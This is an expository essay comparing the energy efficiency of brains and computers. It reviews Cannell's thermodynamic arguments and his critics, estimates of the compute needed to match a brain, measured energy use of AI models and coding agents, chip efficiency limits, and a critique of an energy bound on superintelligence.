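If a device uses energy E to hold a bit, thermal noise flips the bit with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At room temperature, the formula gives an error rate of about 2% for a bit held with 0.1 electronvolts and about 10⁻¹⁷ for a bit held with one electronvolt. Cannell concludes that a reliable computer needs about one electronvolt per bit, more than 50 times the room-temperature Landauer limit of about 0.018 electronvolts, and that an ordinary computer turns all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit.

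A synapse has a strength, and it multiplies the incoming signal by that strength. Cannell assumes that it does so in analogue form, using the number of charged particles that cross the junction to represent the result. Each particle crosses or fails to cross partly at random, so a flow of N particles fluctuates by something like √N, and the synapse can reliably signal only about √N different levels. An accuracy of β bits means 2^β levels, which requires

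N ≈ 2^(2β).

For 8 bits that is 65,536 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He counts 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds and doing the work of up to ten multiplications each time. That makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, which require at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

The other large item is wiring. Cannell divides every wire into tiles one nanometre long, about the quantum wavelength of an electron at these energies, and assumes that each tile must spend the energy of one reliable bit to pass a signal to the next. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, carrying on average 10 bits a second, so the minimum for reliable signalling is

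10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 watt,

or about 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors. Together the two items come to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell allows the brain 10 watts, half the usual estimate, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, and he accepts that this could save more.

He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. He thinks energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain running a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one running at a chip's speed would need 10 megawatts. He argues that a huge, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one that uses the same amount of energy.

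Cannell's best evidence is that his minimums agree with measurements. About 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal, as he calculates, and wires on real chips use about as much energy per millimetre as his tile model predicts. This agreement shows that he has a decent model of how brains and chips work, but it doesn't rule out other designs that use less energy.

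The particle count also depends heavily on the assumed 8 bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, and at that precision his formula requires only 1,024 particles, 64 times fewer than at 8 bits. He defends 8 bits by arguing that synapses vary and the most precise ones dominate the total. He also argues that learning takes more precision than using what one has learned, because a synapse has to add up many small, noisy corrections.

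### Yudkowsky's million and the digital multiplier

Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes a passage in which Cannell says Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain is about a factor of a million from the limit. Yudkowsky repeated his reasons in a later discussion. To transmit one spike, a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, and thousands of ions pass through the cell membrane. The cell must then pump everything back. Each of these steps is irreversible, and Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a process could come within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that anyone who treats this as flipping a single bit will find it wasteful.

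In the rebuttal *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil objects that multiplication doesn't have to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital device that multiplies them and then discards them has to erase at most that many. This takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version.

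Cannell replied that DaemonicSigil hadn't analysed any workable multiplier. By his count, even a minimal digital multiplier for 8-bit numbers has about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 segments of wire, all of which use energy. He is right about the multipliers that engineers build. To get near 0.32 electronvolts, a circuit would have to clear away all its intermediate results reversibly, as in Bennett's scheme. Nobody has practical hardware that does this, but physics permits it, so Cannell's analogue minimum isn't a physical limit.

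Most of the disagreement between Cannell and Yudkowsky comes from this choice. If the brain uses 10 watts to do 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, each takes 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The table compares that energy with four possible minimums, calculated from the figures above.

| What one synaptic operation has to involve | Minimum energy (joules) | Brain's use divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue multiplication, 8 bits | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 |
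| Analogue multiplication, 5 bits | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 600 |
| Digital multiplication, erasing 16 bits | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 200,000 |
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 million |

If the brain does only 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, every number in the last column is ten times larger. So Cannell's estimate of ten and Yudkowsky's estimate of a million are both defensible, depending on what a synapse has to do and what kind of machine is allowed to do it.

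### Reliable bits and lossless wires

DaemonicSigil also denied that reliability has to take a lot of energy. A bit needs a high energy barrier only while its value is still needed, and a device can recover some of the barrier's energy before erasing the bit. Cannell had cited Michael Frank, the designer of reversible computers, to support his figure of one electronvolt. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank was temporarily assuming in that passage that the device dissipates all the energy.

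To test the point, DaemonicSigil simulated an erasure in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. The model has four states in a row. A particle in one of the outer two represents the bit, and the inner two start at a high energy and act as the barrier. The procedure slowly lowers the inner states, raises the outer ones so that the particle moves inwards, and then performs a standard Landauer erasure on the two inner states. This used 0.81 kT on average and failed with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder method, which pushes the particle over the barrier, used about 20 kT. The first method takes about 1,200 times the particle's typical jumping time, but a computer could make up for that by running many erasers at once.

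Cannell objected that reliably lowering a barrier amounts to moving another bit, which also takes energy, and that anyone who could reliably erase a bit with much less than 40 kT should publish the result. Jun and colleagues had already come close in 2014, when they erased bits slowly and approached the Landauer limit even with a barrier of 13 kT. That barrier is too low for a practical computer, but the experiment contradicts the idea that the barrier's energy is necessarily lost.

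Frank then joined the discussion of *time and energy costs to erase a bit* and confirmed that he had been describing conventional computers, which discard the energy of the signal. He wrote that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. Cannell's figure of an electronvolt is therefore fair for conventional computers but too high to be a fundamental physical limit.

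Cannell's argument about wires is his weakest. Moving a bit doesn't erase any information, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for it. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals almost without loss, but he thought optical parts were too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors were impractical for the foreseeable future.

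Ordinary metal wires don't obey his formula either. Steven Byrnes argued that a wire isn't a row of separate bits. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. Neighbouring parts never hold different values, so there are no surplus states to erase and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists Byrnes as one of four winners of a prize for checking Cannell's technical claims. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's views, offered the prize and chose the winners for their contribution to the debate, not for being right.

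Another winner, a nanoelectronics physicist called spxtr, tested the formula on a commercial coaxial cable, as a third winner, Ege Erdil, had suggested. When a one-watt signal enters 100 metres of the cable, less than a tenth of the power comes out. The cable can still carry about 160 billion bits a second, according to the standard formula for a noisy channel. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as the minimum. A coaxial cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip or a skull, but the tile formula has no term for thickness.

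Cannell's tiles also predict roughly the right electrical capacitance for a metre of wire, a striking coincidence in his favour. Real chips do lose so much energy in their wires because of capacitance, but that loss depends on the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage to a tenth would reduce it a hundredfold, whereas Cannell's figures give only a tenfold saving.

The contest left Gietelink Oldenziel "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, although he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Cannell agreed in the comments on DaemonicSigil's rebuttal that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, much of his argument still holds. Brains and today's chips are both irreversible machines that discard the energy of their signals and use a lot of energy to move information. If engineers keep building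 machines like that, they may find it hard to beat the brain by a large factor at the kind of work it does. This forecast about engineering depends on nobody finding a better way to do any of these things.

The same goes for his argument about size. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A commenter on the rebuttal pointed out that Cannell had used the formula for an object that cools only by radiation, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. Cannell answered that coolant has limits too. Halving the radius halves the wire length and, at best, the heat, but it leaves only a quarter of the surface area for removing that heat. This is a difficulty for designers, though Cannell said little else in his argument depended on it.

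### Whether efficiency holds back capability

Byrnes thought the question hardly mattered even if Cannell is right about hardware, because a machine doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be as capable. He noted that if a server performed as well as a brain but used a thousand times the power, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour.

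Cannell largely agreed, except about robots, which have to carry their energy with them. He calculated that the world's power, just under 5 terawatts by his figure, would run only 250 million such machines, but he thought the supply of chips would run out long before the electricity did. He also estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors of 2021 could hold one model the size of a brain and run 1,000 copies of it, at roughly a kilowatt per copy, or a hundred times the brain's power. Even so, he thought people could train such a model within about a month if they knew the brain's remaining secrets. So the most prominent defender of the brain's efficiency thinks, as McCarthy did, that human-level machines depend on finding the missing ideas.

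Cannell's inference about takeoff is weaker than his account of the hardware. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, critics pointed out that a machine can gain computing power by using more chips, even inefficient ones. Cannell replied that factories take years to expand and that training GPT-4 had already used a noticeable share of Nvidia's best chips. Limited chip supply is a reason to expect delay, but it is unrelated to how efficient brains are.

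Better software could also speed up a takeoff, and calculations about synapses don't limit that. Cannell thinks the brain's software is probably efficient too, because the same evolution produced it, but he called this argument "softer and less quantitative". One critic objected that people differ much more in ability than in the energy their brains use, which suggests the software has room to improve. Cannell attributed the differences in ability to variation in brains, compounded by different experience. He added that evolution would maintain such variety because some of the abilities people now prize require a long childhood, which isn't always an advantage.

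### How much computing would match a brain?

Cannell's budget depends on the brain doing at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined the evidence for such figures after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate brain-equivalent compute, a rate of computing, in FLOP/s, that would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right program.

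The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. This range assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second, with 1 to 100 FLOPs for each. He thought that learning would probably fit within the same 100 FLOPs, though he was very unsure. He expected the brain's other signals to add little. For example, neurons release larger molecules, but these diffuse slowly, reach whole groups of cells at once, and may take several hundred spikes to release. The estimate would be higher if a program had to update every synapse every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrived. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

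The functional method takes a part of the brain that machines can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure what all of the visual cortex does. He took the estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not far too low. Some recent models of retinal cells give higher estimates, but he considered them even weaker evidence.

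The limit method starts from the maximum number of bits that a 20-watt brain could erase under the Landauer limit, about 6.7 × 10²¹ a second. If a machine needs at most one FLOP per erased bit, that many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. This is only an upper bound, because the brain may use more than the minimum energy for each erasure. If it uses a million times the minimum, it erases a million times fewer bits, but the method still gives the same estimate. Carlsmith acknowledged that even the upper bound isn't certain, since the step from erased bits to FLOPs needs its own argument. Still, he put the probability that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

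Cannell criticised Carlsmith for leaving out the energy of wiring, and claimed that physics does not allow much more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. But this tighter limit relies on his figures for the minimum energy used by synapses and wires. Without them, the limit goes back up by a factor of several million.

The communication method compares how much information a brain and a computer can move. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and hadn't vetted any estimates. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* uses a benchmark that measures how many links of a large network a computer can follow each second. By that measure, the brain can follow between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. That range runs from slightly below the rate of Sequoia, the best supercomputer of the time, to about thirty times its rate.

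Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, provided the machine also has sufficient memory and can move data quickly. None of his methods gives the minimum computing power needed, because the most efficient program for a task may work differently from the brain. These methods therefore cannot test McCarthy's claim about the computers of 1976.

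Cannell's comparison also depends on how much computation a brain performs. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that Carlsmith estimates what it takes to model a brain and doesn't claim to estimate how much computation the brain itself performs. If much of what a synapse does has no effect on thought, a machine could skip it, and the brain's energy per useful operation would be higher than the 10⁻¹⁴ joules used in the table.

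### What the brain spends its energy on

Estimates of the brain's actual energy use suggest that most of it goes to keeping neurons ready and sending signals. Levy and Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, which would make computation less than 3% of the two combined. In contrast, Cannell's theoretical minimum energies for wiring and synapses are about equal.

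Other studies divide the energy differently. Carlsmith cites a 2003 estimate by Peter Lennie that 28% of the neocortex's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons, 13% goes to spikes, and another 13% goes to pumping out the ions that spikes let in. A further 10% maintains the resting voltage of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. According to *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, most estimates for the mammalian cortex find that synaptic transmission uses more energy than spikes. A synapse both delivers a signal and changes the signal's size, so a ratio like Levy and Calvert's depends heavily on whether synaptic energy is counted as communication or computation.

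If communication does dominate, the brain uses most of its energy on the activity for which thermodynamics sets no minimum. That favours Yudkowsky's side of the argument about physical limits. It is less encouraging for engineers, because their machines also use much more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for a chip to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 million femtojoules to fetch them from memory.

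### Food and the number of neurons

The human brain uses so much of the body's energy that evolution would have favoured making it efficient. The brain takes 3–4% of resting energy in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes, but 20–25% in adult humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. It takes about 87% in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old.

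*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* attributes the human share to the number of neurons. Across species, the brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, and a human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would. A human has around 90 billion, including 16 billion in the cortex, the most recorded in any mammal, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. If 90 billion neurons use 20 watts, each extra billion requires a little under five kilocalories a day, and doubling the total would require about 410 more.

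An animal that forages may not have those calories to spare. In a 2012 model by Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, the food a primate can gather in an hour rises with its body mass to the power 0.526. By a common rule, the energy its body needs rises faster, with mass to the power 0.75. A primate twice as heavy would then have to forage about 17% longer each day to feed its body, even without extra neurons. Because foraging time is limited, primates would have to trade body size against the number of neurons.

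*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that this model's exponent comes from only ten species of non-human primates, which mostly eat plants and fruit, and that early humans probably ate more meat and fat. The paper tests the trade-off again, assuming that the food gathered per hour doesn't depend on body size. Even then, whether an animal can support many neurons depends on how efficiently it forages.

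One commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objected to the whole debate because a machine with a power line doesn't have to find food. The commenter wrote that our ancestors' diet set the brain's power at about 12 watts, and that the size of head a woman can give birth to set its volume. Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a machine could do more computing than any brain by using more power. An electric kettle uses about 2 kilowatts, more than a hundred times as much as the brain.

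Cannell and his critics disagreed about the benefits of a bigger brain. One critic suggested giving a brain-like program three times as many neurons as any human has, so that it could hold richer thoughts at once. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and no number of chimpanzees working together at high speed could do human science. Cannell replied that language made most of that difference, because it let each generation learn from everyone before it, and that enlarging the brain again wouldn't automatically bring another such change. He expected the main advantage of digital minds to be speed, and by his own calculation, energy use rises in proportion to speed.

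## How does the energy use of machines compare with that of people, and how far can it fall?

Cannell estimated that the chips of 2021 could run a model the size of a brain on about a kilowatt. Chips have improved since then, and researchers have started to measure how much energy AI systems use for real work. Machines can be compared with people by operations per joule, which covers only the hardware and relies on an estimate of how much the brain computes. Comparing the energy that a person and a machine use for the same task also accounts for the software and doesn't require that estimate.

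### Energy per operation

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, a 20-watt brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, its newest for data centres. The site's speed depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number, because they multiply shorter numbers faster. The site can do 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 7 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10²¹ with 4-bit numbers. The table divides the brain's operations per joule by the site's, so a number above 1 means the brain is more efficient.

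| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Against 16-bit arithmetic | Against 8-bit | Against 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10¹⁵ | 31 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,100 | 710 | 360 |

All three brain estimates lie within the range that Carlsmith found plausible, so the machine could be anywhere from 28 times more efficient than the brain to 3,100 times less efficient. If synapses are accurate to about 5 bits, as measurements from the hippocampus suggest, the 4-bit and 8-bit columns give the fairest comparison. In those columns, the brain is four to seven times more efficient than the machine under Carlsmith's central estimate.

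These figures cover the whole site. The chip alone performs 1.9 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule at the 1,800 watts assumed for one configuration in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, which reduces the brain's lead to a factor of 2.6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the chip's power rating at 2,300 watts. If that is right, the site may not be able to run every chip at full speed, because it has only 2,500 watts per chip for everything.

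Much of the recent improvement comes from using less precise numbers. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, at 1,800 watts, does 2.2 × 10¹², or 1.6 times as many. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit ones.

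Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two graphics processors (GPUs) running Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. When it handled one request at a time, the server used 29.8 joules per token. A model like this does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the server performed about 2 × 10⁹ operations per joule, nearly 30,000 times fewer than a brain would at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The GPUs have to fetch the parameters from memory for every token, but batching lets the server process many requests together with one fetch. At the highest load tested, with up to about 20 requests at once, the server used 0.92 joules per token, which reduced the brain's advantage to a factor of about 850.

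Power use alone is an even poorer measure of efficiency. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But a supercomputer does far more arithmetic than a laptop. Frontier, the fastest in 2023, did 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. That is about 1/600 of the brain's 5 × 10¹³, though Frontier's operations are much more precise.

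### Energy per finished task

The energy a person uses for an hour's work depends on what is included. The brain alone uses 20 watt-hours (Wh). That is 20–25% of an adult's resting energy, so the whole body at rest uses up to 100 Wh. The widest measure is a person's share of national electricity use, which covers offices and factories as well as homes. Hunner (2026) puts this share at 12,712 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year in the United States, or about 1,450 Wh an hour.

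A short chatbot answer uses little energy. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google put a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 Wh in 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put a ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh. A brain uses 0.24 Wh in 43 seconds. Google's figure includes the rest of the data centre as well as the AI chips, but Altman didn't specify what his covers.

Longer answers use more energy. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates that a query that makes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write at length uses 10.6 Wh on a heavily used server, about what a brain uses in half an hour. The paper also found that earlier estimates which ignored batching and similar savings were 4 to 20 times too high.

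Machines and people can be compared directly on competition mathematics. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the GPU energy that 86 freely downloadable models used on seven tests, including the AIME, an exam for strong American school students. Models that scored above 80% on the AIME used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer. Google's total energy use is about 1.7 times that of its AI chips. If the same ratio applies here, a whole data centre would use roughly 2.6 to 85 Wh per correct answer.

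Human contestants get three hours for 15 problems. In that time, a brain uses 60 Wh and the whole body uses 300 Wh. A contestant who solved every problem would use 4 Wh of brain energy per problem, and one who solved five would use 12 Wh. So the most efficient machines can already do this work on less energy than a brain, though the task is narrow and suits machines well.

Programming is harder to compare. Luo and colleagues also ran an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The tasks in this benchmark are repairs to faults in real software. Each took 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, counting the whole server but not the building's cooling. If a programmer needs an hour for the same repair, the machine uses about 40 times as much energy as the programmer's brain and eight times as much as the body, but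 less than the programmer's share of national electricity use over that hour.

A commercial service would use less energy per task, because this server ran a single agent and couldn't batch its requests. Batching accounts for much of the 32-fold difference between 29.8 and 0.92 joules per token. If batching saved agents as much, a task would take about 26 Wh. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an agent keeps rereading a growing record of its work, which takes up memory the server needs for batching.

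A smaller model can also use much less energy. In *AgentStop* (2026), a coding agent running on a consumer device used about 3 Wh for each failed attempt at the same benchmark. It solved 18.8% of the tasks. If successful attempts used a similar amount of energy, the agent used around 16 Wh per solved task, counting failed attempts. This is slightly less than a brain uses in an hour, but the tasks it solved were presumably the easier ones.

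| Work | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Gemini prompt | 0.24 | Data centre |
| Correct AIME answer, strong open models | 1.5–50 | GPUs only |
| AIME problem, one request at a time | 87 | Server |
| SWE-bench attempt, small model | 3 | Processors of a consumer device |
| SWE-bench task, one agent at a time | 830 | Server |
| One hour of a person's work | 20 | Brain |
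| One hour of a person's work | 100 | Body |
| One hour of a person's work | 1,450 | Share of US electricity |

Google's figure for a typical prompt is a poor guide to the energy use of agents, because a single user request can set off a long chain of model calls (Mytton, *Energy use of AI inference*). Two heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have estimated the electricity it used in data centres from their own records. Couch worked out the energy per token and applied it to his logs, which gave about 1,300 Wh a day (*Electricity use of AI coding agents*, 2026). The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked the 1,138 prompts he typed over eight weeks and estimated about 600 Wh for a median session and 3,000 Wh for an average day, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His daily average works out to about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times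 Google's figure.

Hausfather's daily total could plausibly be from 1,200 to 5,900 Wh, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed. In an eight-hour day, a person's brain uses 160 Wh and the whole body uses 800 Wh. His agents would have to do the work of about 19 people to be as efficient as human brains, or of about four to be as efficient as human bodies. He measured how much he used the agents, which doesn't show how much work they replaced.

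Counting the energy used by a person's whole body or household overstates what a machine would save. A programmer who hands a task to an agent still eats and lives in a heated house, so the agent's electricity adds to the total. The wider measures are useful for estimating the energy needed to maintain a worker, but not how much society would save tomorrow by using the machine. None of these figures include the energy used to train a model or bring up a person.

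Changes in software could save a lot of energy on existing hardware. Yang and Armour found that most models used at least two or three times as much energy as another model that scored just as well, and in one case 27 times as much. Switching on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. In each class of hardware they tested, a model without thinking mode came within five points of the top score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

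### How far ordinary silicon can go

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They calculated the energy of one 4-bit operation as the energy to switch its transistors plus the energy to charge the wires between them:

E = QN + CLNV²

Here Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, each with one wire. C is the electrical capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, and V is the voltage.

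They let Q range from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because the bits have to be reliable. They let N range from 30 to 3,000, because a bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, and a real chip needs extra circuits for control. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. Drawing values at random from these ranges, they got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, give or take a factor of five.

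They put this at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. Rubin, with 4-bit numbers and 1,800 watts, could still improve by a factor of about 240. This is larger than the H100's factor because they measured the H100 with 16-bit numbers and assumed that 4-bit operations would take a sixteenth of the energy, whereas 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin is only about nine times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin could improve by a factor of about 130.

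At the efficiency ceiling, a chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second on 0.2 watts, a hundredth of what the brain uses. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the chip would need 21 watts, about the same as the brain. So even conventional chips could use less energy per operation than the brain, unless the brain performs more operations a second than most of Carlsmith's estimates suggest.

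By Ho and his colleagues' scaling rule, an 8-bit operation at the ceiling would take about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. This is slightly less than Cannell's minimum for an analogue synapse, although Cannell expected digital multipliers to use much more energy than that.

The ceiling may be optimistic because the calculation includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. The paper puts the energy for reading one bit from today's main memory at about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. Reading a 4-bit number would then take about 100,000 times as much energy as an operation at the ceiling. A chip could get close to the ceiling only if it used each number many times after fetching it, or if engineers made memory far more efficient.

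### Chips that work differently

The estimate leaves out designs that don't fit its assumptions, such as analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible chips. One reversible approach, called adiabatic, charges and drains a circuit's wires slowly enough to recover most of the energy. Ho and his colleagues excluded it because chips would have to be substantially redesigned to keep the signals in step.

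Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the nervous system, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. In 2023, IBM's researchers reported measurements on a working chip, NorthPole, which recognised 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. However, the image-recognition network fit in the chip's own memory, and the largest language models would not. Intel claimed in 2024 that its Hala Point system could do up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. That is about 1.5 times Rubin's official peak at 1,800 watts, so copying the brain's design doesn't by itself give a large advantage in ordinary arithmetic.

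Thermodynamic sampling chips use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Some AI methods need huge numbers of random choices, and a circuit that fluctuates by itself can supply them using little energy. In 2025, the start-up Extropic projected that its design could match GPUs on a simple image-generation test with about 10,000 times less energy. The company calculated this factor from a model of a complete device and didn't measure it on a real one. The test also doesn't show that the method would work for the reasoning or programming tasks in the table above.

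### Would superintelligence need more power than civilisation has?

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023), two neuroscientists argue that energy is a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to human-level AI on current chips, and even more so to superintelligence, by which they mean a machine significantly more intelligent than people. They estimate its power as

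E = E_brain × f × G × s,

where E_brain is a brain's power, f is how much less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. With their preferred values this is

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W,

or about 2% of the Sun's output. Even if the machine only has to surpass one person, it needs 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

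The value of f matters most. It comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan multiplied this by 10,000 to reach the size of a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.3 × 10⁸, but they state 9 × 10⁸, so their final figures are about four times too high even on their own assumptions.

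A much bigger problem is that they treat the computing needed to simulate neurons in detail as the amount that intelligence requires. To simulate a whole human brain in real time, their model would have to do about 4 × 10²³ operations a second. That is about 60 times the number of bits that a 20-watt brain could erase each second under the Landauer limit, and 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. Most of those operations reproduce the behaviour of ion channels and cell membranes. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator likewise takes far more computing than the calculator itself does.

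Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming. Their analogy is that a car must do the same work as an ox to pull a cart a given distance. But here they assume what they need to prove. Friction and distance set a minimum for the work of pulling a cart, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula has no term for the number of steps in a calculation. Stiefel and Coggan's assumption also contradicts McCarthy's rule that heavy computation is a sign of poor understanding.

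The next table keeps their equation and factor of three but changes the computation per brain and the hardware. For the hardware, it uses the peak speed of Nvidia's site with 8-bit numbers, and Ho and his colleagues' ceiling for the chip alone with 4-bit numbers.

| Computing needed per brain | Hardware | To surpass one person | To surpass eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | Stiefel and Coggan's estimate | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
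| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Rubin | 43 kW | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Rubin | 430 W | 3.4 × 10¹² W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Ceiling for ordinary silicon | 0.6 W | 5 × 10⁹ W |

The energy barrier disappears when the comparison is with a single person. Actual power use would be higher because chips seldom reach their peak speed, but even a thousandfold shortfall in speed would raise the total in the third row to only 430 kilowatts. Surpassing all of humanity on today's hardware would still take about three times the generating capacity of the United States, so energy limits how many human-sized minds anyone could run.

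It is hard to see why a superintelligence would need eight billion of them, though. In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint of the same argument, Stiefel and Coggan counted only eight million people, reasoning that about 1% of the population plans and coordinates society's activities and spends a tenth of its time doing so. The published version uses a thousand times as many. Stiefel and Coggan also concede that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but their equation still multiplies by the number of people.

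### When the gap matters

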